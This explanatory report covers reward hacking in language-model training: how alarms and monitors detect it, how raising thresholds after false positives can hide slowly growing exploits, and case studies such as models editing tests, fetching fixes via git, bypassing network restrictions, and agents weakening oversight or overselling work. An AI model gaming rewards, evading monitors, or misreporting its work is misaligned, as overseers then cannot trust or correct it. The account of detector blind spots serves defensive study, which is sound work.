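# How tuning training alarms after false positives affects the detection of slow reward hacking

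## What is a training alarm, and what can it see?

A training alarm is an automatic warning that something may have gone wrong while a developer is training an AI model. Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. Nobody can read everything a model produces during this training, so developers use software to check it first. Most of the warnings turn out to be harmless, so operators raise the threshold for a warning, let the baseline for normal behavior shift with the data, or dismiss warnings more readily. These changes may also hide real problems that grow gradually, especially a kind of cheating called reward hacking.

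In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program or a second model scores the attempt. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Each round of this is a training step, and it usually covers many attempts. A rollout is the full record of one attempt, including the text the model wrote, the commands it ran and its final answer. An environment consists of the task, its tools and the scoring code.

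A developer wants a coding model to write programs that work, but no formula measures that directly, so the developer scores something close to it, such as whether a set of tests passes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, and the score used in training, the proxy reward, as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$. They say reward hacking occurs when training to increase $\tilde{r}$ moves the model toward outputs that do well on $\tilde{r}$ and worse on $r^*$, so that the model earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

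Suppose a model has to fix a program that sorts dates wrongly, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model can fix the sorting or, if it has permission to write to the test file, edit the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. Either way it earns 1, and the training algorithm reinforces the behavior that earned it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes an open-source version of this setup, a coding environment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, can overwrite the tests that score it. Hacks can also occur outside coding. The same paper has a medical conversation environment that partly rewards flattery, and Wang and colleagues collect cases of padded answers, invented reasoning and manipulation of the scoring model.

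### Three kinds of alarm

The cheapest kind is a rule on the run's metrics. Training software already computes a handful of numbers at each step, and the rule compares one of them with a limit. The mean reward shows how well the attempts score, and the variance of the reward shows how much they differ from one another. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next word is; it falls toward zero when the model has settled on one way of answering. For distance from the starting model the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

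$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to a text $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and the average runs over texts from the current model. von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide, adds the length of the model's responses, because padding is one of the easiest things for a model to learn. He recommends investigating any change of more than 30% in the mean length.

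None of these numbers shows what the model did. Wang and colleagues point out that KL divergence, for example, adds up every deviation into a single figure regardless of direction, so a model can take on a sycophantic tone with very little increase in KL. They also note that severe over-optimization of the proxy routinely happens even under strict KL limits. Metric rules are still worth having because they add almost no overhead. Large companies track such statistics too. Microsoft (2026), for example, describes computing rolling windows and percentiles during its runs to catch instability early. The alarm normally goes to whoever is running the job.

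A monitor, by contrast, reads the rollouts. It is often a language model instructed to look for misconduct, and it judges a particular attempt, for example by reporting that the model edited the tests. Reading everything closely takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI does it in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models. By October 2026, the stages described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) were activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally,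 a human response.

For the most serious flags, OpenAI's software pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. OpenAI lists the system's targets as unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, so it isn't clear that the system would flag a model that pads its answers to please a grader.

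Environment reviews examine the task instead of the model. Software searches the instructions, tools and scoring code for ways to earn reward without doing the work, such as a test file that the model can edit or scoring code that rewards something other than what the prompt specifies. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that the company ran such a review before training its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company found and fixed numerous faulty environments, but it missed others and trained on them, and it had not quantified how well the review works.

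Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes an automated review of all environments both before and during runs, with a person ruling on the flags. So the alarm goes first to a human reviewer and then, if the reviewer upholds it, to whoever has to fix the environment. This kind of review can catch a loophole before any model has used it, which a metric rule cannot do. It is much less useful for telling whether a model has found the loophole and how fast use of it is spreading.

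### A small public tool: rlwatch

rlwatch is a small open-source Python library with public documentation for its settings, which makes it a convenient specimen of a metric alarm. (It is no guide to what Anthropic or OpenAI run.) Its developer built it for people who start a run, go to sleep and wake up to find that the model collapsed twelve hours ago. The user adds two lines to the training script, and the library then checks the metrics at each step.

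rlwatch's main detector for reward hacking, which the developer documents in *Reward hacking proxy*, tracks the variance of the reward. The idea is that scores spread apart once some rollouts use an exploit and others do not. By default, the detector ignores the first 50 steps, when rewards are noisy, and uses the variance over the next 20 steps as its baseline, the record of normal behavior with which it compares later values. A 100-step rolling buffer stores the history of the variance, but the baseline stays fixed. At each later step, the detector raises a warning if the variance is above 3 times the baseline and a critical alarm if it is above 6 times. These two limits are thresholds, the values a detector's signal must pass before an alarm goes out.

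How much this rule can catch depends heavily on the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, if a share $p$ of the attempts at a step pass, the variance across them is $p(1-p)$, which can never exceed 0.25. If a model passes 1% of its attempts during the baseline steps, the baseline variance is 0.0099, and the warning comes when the variance exceeds 0.0297, at a pass rate of about 3.1%. Honest progress from 1% to just over 3% would therefore set it off. If the model starts at 20%, the baseline variance is 0.16 and the threshold is 0.48, which is above the maximum possible variance. A model that went from 20% to 100% by editing tests would never trigger the warning, and its variance would end at zero. The documentation suggests a higher multiplier for sparse 0-or-1 rewards, which would help prevent the false alarm in the first case but would not help the rule catch the test editing.

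A second check in the same detector collects up to 200 scores and applies Hartigan's dip test, which tests whether a distribution has a single peak. It warns when the p-value drops below 0.05, on the theory that the scores have split into two clusters, one from normal behavior and one from the hack. The check makes more sense for graded scores than for pass-or-fail scores, which form two clusters even without a hack.

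The other detectors in rlwatch's *Detectors* work similarly. The table gives the defaults for the metrics introduced above, with details from rlwatch's *KL divergence explosion* and *Entropy collapse*. Three further detectors check for numerical breakdown in the training algorithm.

| Signal | Compared with | Warning | Critical alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | Frozen baseline from 20 steps | Above 3 times baseline | Above 6 times baseline |
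| KL divergence | Rolling baseline, last 100 steps | 3 standard deviations above the mean | 4.5 standard deviations above the mean |
| Entropy | Fixed limit of 1.0 | Below the limit for 25 steps in a row | Below the limit for 50 steps in a row |
| Mean reward | Its own previous value | 50 steps in the same direction, total change above 0.1 | None |

Unlike the variance rule, the KL rule uses a rolling baseline, which the software recomputes from recent data. If KL rises slowly, the baseline can rise with it, so the alarm may not go off.

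Each alarm appears on the user's console with a recommended action. According to rlwatch's *Alerts*, the user can also send it to Slack, Discord, email or another web service. After an alarm, the library suppresses repeats from the same detector at the same severity for 100 steps, and it sends at most 50 alarms in a run. These limits keep a malfunctioning detector from flooding the user with alarms, but if harmless spikes use up all 50, the library won't send an alarm for anything else in that run.

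### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose an environment review covers 100 environments, of which 20 have a loophole, and flags 24. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has a loophole | 16 real alarms | 4 misses |
| Sound | 8 false positives | 72 correctly left alone |

A false positive is an alarm when nothing is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that flag a real problem, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Suppose the reviewers tire of false positives and raise the threshold, and the review then flags only 14 environments, 12 of which have a loophole. Precision rises to 86% and sensitivity falls to 60%. The size of the trade-off will vary, but if nothing else changes, a higher threshold can only remove alarms, so sensitivity stays the same or falls.

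The reviewers in this example would notice the improvement but probably not the loss. They can calculate precision from the alarms they already check, but a missed loophole gives them nothing to check until someone finds it by other means. To measure sensitivity, a developer needs a set of known problems.

Anthropic ran such a test of its rollout monitoring for the April report, using a varied set of realistic reward hacks. The monitoring caught about 90% of them often enough that the company would have rated each a severe issue had it emerged in training. That is a good result for known hacks, but the figure is a share of hacks, not of individual rollouts, and it doesn't show how soon the monitoring would flag a hack that begins in a handful of rollouts. The monitoring did not reliably catch some hacks that are hard to tell from ordinary work when reading a rollout. In some of these, the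 model did only the part of the task that would be graded or went looking for "free points". In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it.

### Learning and cheating both raise the reward

rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* describes a detector for gradual hacking, which warns when the mean reward has moved in one direction for 50 consecutive steps. The detector has no critical level, because a steady rise might be hacking or might be the model getting better at its task: "The detector can't tell the difference." rlwatch's *Playbook* advises reading the model's outputs and, if they look good, considering a longer warm-up or a longer required streak to reduce future false positives. A recalibration is any such change to a detector or its handling rules made in response to past alarms. Lengthening the warm-up or the streak is a reasonable reaction to a harmless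 alarm, but it also makes the detector slower to warn the next time, whatever the cause of the rise.

The rule is already a poor fit for the slowest cases, because one downward step resets the count. Slow exploitation here means reward hacking that grows by less per step than the ordinary step-to-step noise in the signal. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and independent between steps, and the mean reward climbs by one standard deviation of that noise at every step, which is the top of the slow range. The chance that any given 50 steps all go up is still below one in 500,000. Smoothing the reward before checking it would help, but it would add some delay.

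No choice of settings removes the ambiguity in the signal. Training is meant to raise the proxy reward, and a model passes more tests whether it learns to repair programs or to edit the tests. Training loss, the error figure that the algorithm tries to reduce, does not distinguish the two either because, according to *EvalStop*, it keeps falling throughout the hacking.

The true objective would separate the two cases, but nobody observes it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got around this by deliberately planting a bias in the reward. It could then compare the proxy with a clean reward, and it dated the hacking from the point where a gap between the two appeared together with visible shortcut behavior. In an ordinary run, the developer has only the proxy, which rises with both successful learning and successful cheating.

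## Does reward hacking build up slowly or arrive suddenly?

The worry about tuning alarms depends on reward hacking growing slowly. If it always arrived in one large jump, operators could raise their thresholds a good deal and still catch it. Slow growth does occur, though developers have published few curves that show it step by step. There is also good evidence that hacking can stay rare for much of a run and then take over.

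### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of slow build-up is mostly harmless. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After the GPT-5.1 launch, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

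OpenAI writes that this 175% rise did not look especially alarming at the time. That is easy to believe, because a word that had appeared in 4 of every 100,000 answers (a hypothetical base rate) would now appear in 11, and one "little goblin" in an answer does no damage. The company did not find the cause until after it launched GPT-5.4 a few months later, when staff and users noticed an even bigger rise.

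A second analysis traced most of the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick, which had standing instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other traffic.

The instructions explained part of this. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, so OpenAI had been rewarding the words without knowing it.

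The habit did not stay where the reward was. OpenAI tracked mentions over training both with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in each, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some rewarded rollouts contained creatures, OpenAI reused model-written rollouts as examples, and the next model learned the habit from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

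OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

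OpenAI contrasts the goblin habit with bugs that appear as "a tanking eval or a spiking training metric", which engineers can trace to one cause. No evaluation fell and no training metric spiked, so an ordinary metric alarm had nothing to detect, whatever its threshold. People noticed the habit by reading answers. Counting the word "goblin" during training would have shown the rise much earlier, but only if someone had thought to track that word.

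This fits the definition of reward hacking, since the model earned reward in a way its designers had not intended, although OpenAI's post does not use the term. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes it as an early example of a complex feedback loop. It is strong evidence that a rewarded shortcut can spread for months without showing up in the usual metrics, but weaker evidence about serious hacks, because a model that stops doing its tasks properly is more likely to do worse on some evaluation.

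### Two discoveries at Anthropic

Anthropic has published cases of more serious behavior, but with much less detail about timing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by returning the exact values the tests expected, and sometimes by changing the tests. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic attributes this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The model usually did this only after several legitimate attempts had failed, so the behavior was infrequent in normal use and user testing missed it. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts, and Anthropic introduced partial mitigations before launch.

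In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not detected this model's propensity to reward hack "until late in training". The hacking may have grown slowly, begun late, or been common for a long time while nobody was looking in the right place. The last possibility has some support. When Anthropic ran classifiers over the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts, no test-gaming appeared, even though the same style of monitoring had helped uncover it elsewhere.

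The other case is Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of the model's reinforcement learning after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic describes this as an undesirable generalization from environments whose prompts did mention one. The goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt in a similar way. The model also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

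Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that predated the behavior, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again. Going by the checkpoint, the model went from not having learned the habit to showing it noticeably in about three days or less. This was not necessarily sudden, since the company does not report how many training steps those days covered or how the rate of the behavior changed from one step to the next. The best reading is that the behavior grew within the run and people caught it fairly early.

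Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview illustrates how rare a serious hack can be. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior, and researchers reviewed the results. The most notable finding was that the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

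At those rates, a step with 1,000 rollouts would contain one attempt every other step on average. Even if every success turned a reward of 0 into a reward of 1, the mean reward would rise by only 0.0001, which is too little for any threshold on mean reward to detect. The rates are also averages over training, so the attempts could have been spread evenly over training or concentrated in a short burst. Not every unwanted behavior grows as training goes on. Anthropic later found biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but its rate did not rise.

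### Coding agents that look up the answer

Alibaba's Qwen team published curves for software repair tasks with and without a block on hacking. Each task gives the model an old snapshot of a real open-source project with a known bug and rewards it for fixing the bug. The project's developers have since fixed the bug, so the answer is in the project's later history, which a model can sometimes reach with git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code.

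The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual protection, which is to remove the links and labels that lead to later versions of a project. The team did this before training and it worked for a while, but in later stages of reinforcement learning "many new ways of reward hacking emerge". The model reconnected the project to GitHub, copied the repository again or downloaded its history with other tools. The team could not cut off the network because the model needed it to install packages and read documentation.

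The team instead wrote a rule that blocks any command containing both a repository link and a network keyword such as "git" or "curl". The rule also tells the model what it did wrong. The team then plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repair tasks, against training steps with and without the blocker. With the blocker, the model's average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 over training, which the team interprets as an emerging ability to work on long tasks. Manual inspection of the rollouts confirmed that the blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking.

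Without the blocker, the model learned to retrieve the answers as its capability increased. Rogero redraws the two curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. Neither the benchmark score nor the training reward distinguishes copied fixes from honest ones, so the Qwen team needed the comparison run and manual inspection to tell them apart. The timing suggests that there was little or no hacking while the model was too weak to find the new routes, but it does not establish how fast hacking grew once the model had found them.

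Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct signal for the same kind of loophole. In an experiment with Qwen3-32B, the company left the faulty task images unrepaired and counted keywords such as "git log --all" in the rollouts as training went on. This count measures the hack itself, so honest progress does not raise it much. But a developer can only choose keywords for hacks it already knows about, and a count of history searches would miss a model that downloads a fresh copy of the repository.

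### A slow climb in a single run

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, gives the clearest measurement of slow growth in reward hacking within one run, although the researchers considered the experiment a failure. The experiment used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own faulty grading program, and a secure grader scored the same answers. EleutherAI trained mainly the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 against the faulty graders and tracked the gap between the two scores.

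In the example run that EleutherAI plots, the gap increased about five times more slowly than the reward. The group tried single-turn and multi-turn training, and varied the mix of exploits and the settings. In the runs it had the resources to study, hacking rates were high only when it explicitly told the models to look for hacks. Even the slow rise overstates the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that passed when faulty graders had too few tests.

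The slow growth of reward hacking may be partly due to the models. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen 3 32B were both given supervised fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit. Without being told to look for exploits of 13 new kinds, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. That would slow its growth, because each success would reinforce hacking on only a few similar problems.

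### Evidence of sudden change

Older work points toward abrupt shifts. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments: traffic control, a pandemic response, blood glucose management and an Atari game. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell sharply at a critical point, a change they called a phase transition.

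In one example, cars merge onto a highway, and the designers want short commutes but reward average speed. Smaller models let the controlled car merge, which slows the others a little. Above a certain size, the model stops the car on the ramp so that highway traffic never slows down. The average speed improves, but the stranded passengers' commute gets much longer. Pan and colleagues concluded that such transitions come with little warning and that extrapolating trends would not catch them all.

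But the four transitions occurred as the researchers increased model size, by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the environment. They compared separately trained models, so the sharp drop is a difference between a smaller model and a larger one, and does not show that hacking jumps from one training step to the next. For one faulty reward in the Atari game, they also varied the number of training steps. The true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell as training continued, but they reported no transition. These results come from simulations that predate current language-model training. They give developers a reason to expect surprises when moving to a larger model, but provide little evidence about how hacking develops during a single run.

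Pan and colleagues also found that a sharp change in behavior can be hard to detect. They tested several simple detectors that compared models with a trusted one to identify the problematic ones. On at least one task, every detector had less than a 60% chance of ranking a random problematic model above a random acceptable one (guessing gives 50%). On the pandemic task, one way of measuring the difference in behavior scored 45% and another scored 88%.

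*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides more relevant evidence for a surge within a run. Two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were trained on programming problems with an exploitable reward. For roughly the first 10 steps, the models tried to hack the reward and failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they went back to solving the problems honestly. They then returned to hacking with a better strategy and succeeded. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds. The honest period seems to have helped the later hacking succeed, because the models learned more about what a passing answer looks like.

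In this sequence, an operator could easily mistake an alarm at step 5 for a false positive. The alarm would have correctly detected attempts to hack, but those attempts would have earned no reward, and the next 15 steps would pass without hacking. If the operator then raised the threshold at step 20, the change would come just before the hacking that mattered.

A low rate of hacking at the end of one stage of training can also be followed by a higher rate in the next. *Countdown-Code* (2026) follows models from supervised fine-tuning into reinforcement learning and measures hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B hacked at a rate of 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Both rates were measured at the end of a stage, so they don't show whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

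### When does hacking take over? The SimHack runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has by far the largest set of run histories. It trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, in 325 runs under 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. The runs total 75,399 training steps, or about 232 per run, and more than 19.3 million rollouts.

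The tasks are programming problems with one of two loopholes. In the "overwrite" version, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not show it, and the model can write its own. In the "lazy" version, the model can pass by memorizing the examples printed in the prompt. Either way, passing the loophole's check earns the same reward as passing the real tests:

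$$r = 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the real tests or the loophole's check}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers label every rollout as correct, hacking or other. If $H_t$ is the share of hacking rollouts at step $t$, they define onset as

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\},$$

the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack.

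Deng and colleagues found that a model's hacking rate before training did not reliably predict how soon it reached this point. Some models with a higher initial rate took substantially longer, while others that rarely hacked at first found the exploit and amplified it quickly. In the lazy version, flawed programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start and outright hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over.

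When reward hacking starts depends heavily on the training recipe. More attempts per problem can make it start earlier, probably because the model is more likely to find a rare hack that training can then reinforce. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. One possible reason is that the hard problems then come late in the run, where correct answers are scarce and hacks have little competition.

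The onset of reward hacking also varies by chance between runs of the same recipe. For each of eight recipes, the researchers split ten runs of the 4-billion-parameter model into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by an average of 44.5% for one recipe. Seeing a recipe go well once therefore gives an operator only limited information about when the next run will go wrong.

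SimHack itself is a simulator that predicts onset before a run begins. For every training problem it keeps a set of probabilities $S_t$ that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of outcomes $B_t$ and updates the probabilities:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist ($\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry). The term $\beta$ adds new ones, including a tendency to hack on one problem after hacking was rewarded on another. The researchers fitted both terms to ten runs of the smaller model and simulated each of the larger model's eight recipes 100 times.

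The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of using five real runs. The rank correlation between its predicted onsets and the real ones was 0.85, where 1 would mean it ordered the recipes perfectly. The average slightly understates the error, because both methods have zero error on a recipe with a low learning rate. Those runs probably never reached onset, in which case the researchers record the final step. Without that recipe, the error is about 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with those orders than with four ordinary ones.

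These results suggest that hacking is more predictable than repeated trial runs would indicate, at least for two loopholes and two small models. They are less informative about early growth, because hacking reaches the threshold of half of all rollouts late. Other papers use different criteria. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, or once correctness drops below half its original rate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports onset as an interval because exploitation emerges gradually.

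### A surge can still be slow

The contrast between slow and sudden also depends on how closely one looks. Suppose a model either hacks or does not, and each training step adds the same amount $k$ to the log-odds of hacking, a simple special case of the kind of update SimHack uses. The share of hacking rollouts then follows an S-shaped curve:

$$H_t = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-H_0}{H_0}e^{-kt}}.$$

With invented values of $H_0 = 0.1\%$ and $k = 0.05$, hacking stays below 1% for the first 46 steps and below 10% for the first 94. It passes 50% at step 138 and 90% at step 182. On a plot of the whole run, this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

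Yet the share never rises by more than 1.25 percentage points in a step. With 256 rollouts per step, the default in the SimHack runs, sampling noise in the measured share has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points when the true share is 50%. Both the noise and the growth are smaller early in the run, but the growth stays below the noise throughout, so the entire surge counts as slow exploitation. The same is true of any such curve that takes more than about 35 steps to go from 10% to 90%. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the noise is lower and the limit is about 70 steps.

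This calculation assumes that rollouts are independent and that the monitor labels each one correctly. Real monitors make mistakes, which adds noise. A faster exploit would stand out from that noise, but a rise that looks sudden over a whole run can easily consist of steps that are each too small to notice.

### Three time patterns

When reward hacking grows slowly within a run, it leaves a weak signal that lasts for many steps. A detector that accumulates this signal might catch the hacking, but one that triggers only on a single large deviation is unlikely to.

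Reward hacking that grows slowly across model generations is harder to detect within a single training run. A successor can inherit the habit through its fine-tuning data, as GPT-5.5 apparently did, so a baseline taken at the start of its training already includes some of the problem. To detect the growth, the developer has to compare the new model with an older one and know which behavior to compare.

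If reward hacking stays at a low level for a long time and then surges, the danger is that operators will raise the alarm threshold during the quiet period. Most alarms in that period will be false or will concern hacks that earn almost no reward, so a higher threshold will seem justified. The surge may still trigger the alarm, but later, after training has reinforced the hack more often.

| Case | Pattern | Main uncertainty |
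|---|---|---|
| Goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Slow growth across generations, with some growth within runs | A mostly harmless habit; serious hacks may disturb more metrics |
| EleutherAI's Qwen 3 runs | Slow growth within a run | Weak tests produced many of the apparent hacks |
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | Quiet period, then surge | Two small models and a quiet period of only about 15 steps |
| SimHack runs | Quiet period, then surge in at least some runs | Onset at 50% says little about earlier growth |
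| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Probably a quiet period, then growth late in the run | Speed of growth after the model found new routes |
| Mythos Preview rollback | Growth within a run, over about three days or less | Number of steps and rate of growth |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unclear | Late detection may reflect where Anthropic looked |
| Pan and colleagues' simulations | None of the three: abrupt change with model size | Whether anything similar happens during training |

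## Why are most alarms benign, and what do operators change afterward?

Serious reward hacking can stay rare for much of a run. During that time, even a monitor that does well in tests will raise mostly false alarms, because it wrongly flags some of the honest rollouts, which far outnumber the hacked ones.

### Rare problems and false alarms

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a dataset called MALT in October 2025 to check how well its monitors worked. It contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents doing software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these and judged 1,014 benign. The other 1,676 showed some behavior of interest, such as reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR then used language models as monitors to score the reviewed transcripts from 0 to 10. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the benign transcripts, the best monitors caught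 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Most alarms are benign when hacks are rare. Suppose a training run produces a million rollouts, 0.1% of which are hacks, and a monitor catches 85% of the hacks but also flags 5% of the honest rollouts. It would raise 850 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. If half of the rollouts were hacks, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

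| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hacks | 850 | 150 |
| 999,000 honest rollouts | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Precision is now 850 out of 50,800, or about 1.7%. In general, if a share $b$ of rollouts hack, and the monitor has sensitivity $s$ and flags a share $f$ of honest rollouts,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The 0.1% base rate is an assumption. MALT can't be used to estimate the real rate, because METR searched for hacks using odd scores and keywords, and METR warns against treating the label frequencies as a base rate. Precision would be 0.8% at a base rate of 0.05%, which is roughly how often Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in training, and 26% at a base rate of 2%.

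Two percent is a realistic rate for some misbehavior after release. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In 1.9% of them the agent severely weakened a review or monitoring process without permission, and in 1.8% it severely oversold its work. Almost half of the cases of severely weakened review or monitoring came from a single user with unusually explicit review rules, so that rate was lower for most users.

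The false positive rate also depends heavily on the monitor. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts, flagging any transcript that a detector scored above 50 out of 100. The false positive rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. In the million-rollout example, those rates would produce about 22,000 and 353,000 false alarms. GPT-5 Nano's scores were generally high, so an operator using it would have good reason to raise the threshold.

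When hacking is rare, most alarms can be false even at a strict threshold. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a detector called MultiMax recalled 92% of coding shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. If 0.1% of rollouts contained hacks, about eleven in twelve of its alarms would still be false. For half of all alarms to be real at that hacking rate and 85% sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.085%. MultiMax's 1% threshold also recalled only 71% of shortcuts in tasks where the model could edit the tests, so a single global setting can be much weaker against one kind of hack than the 92% figure suggests.

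Alarms can be useful even when their precision is low. In the worked example, a flagged rollout is about 17 times as likely to be a hack as a random one. Someone who reads 300 flagged rollouts chosen at random should find about five hacks, and has less than a 1% chance of finding none. That is enough to reveal a problem with the run, provided the reader takes flags seriously all the way through the sample.

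### What a false alarm costs

Reviewing false alarms takes staff time. METR chose a 5% false positive rate because that was about what its researchers could handle at the usual scale of its evaluations. In training, the same rate means far more work. At five minutes per flag, which is my own assumption and optimistic for a long transcript, 50,800 flags would take one person about two years of full-time work.

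Software can do much of the reading, but that also costs money. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits analyzing the logs of one incident, in which agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The logs included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A routine false positive costs far less to investigate, because this was a real incident and METR's investigation was very thorough.

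An alarm can also halt a run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious flags requires staff to justify dismissing an alarm, which guards well against complacency. It also makes each false positive disruptive, because three teams have to respond and a harmless event that is hard to explain can stop the work. OpenAI's post gives no count of these alarms.

### When the alarm changes the reward

False positives have different effects when the developer trains on the monitor's verdicts. With a penalty, which subtracts reward from flagged rollouts, a false positive trains the model to avoid honest behavior. Screening only wastes an example, because it drops flagged rollouts from training.

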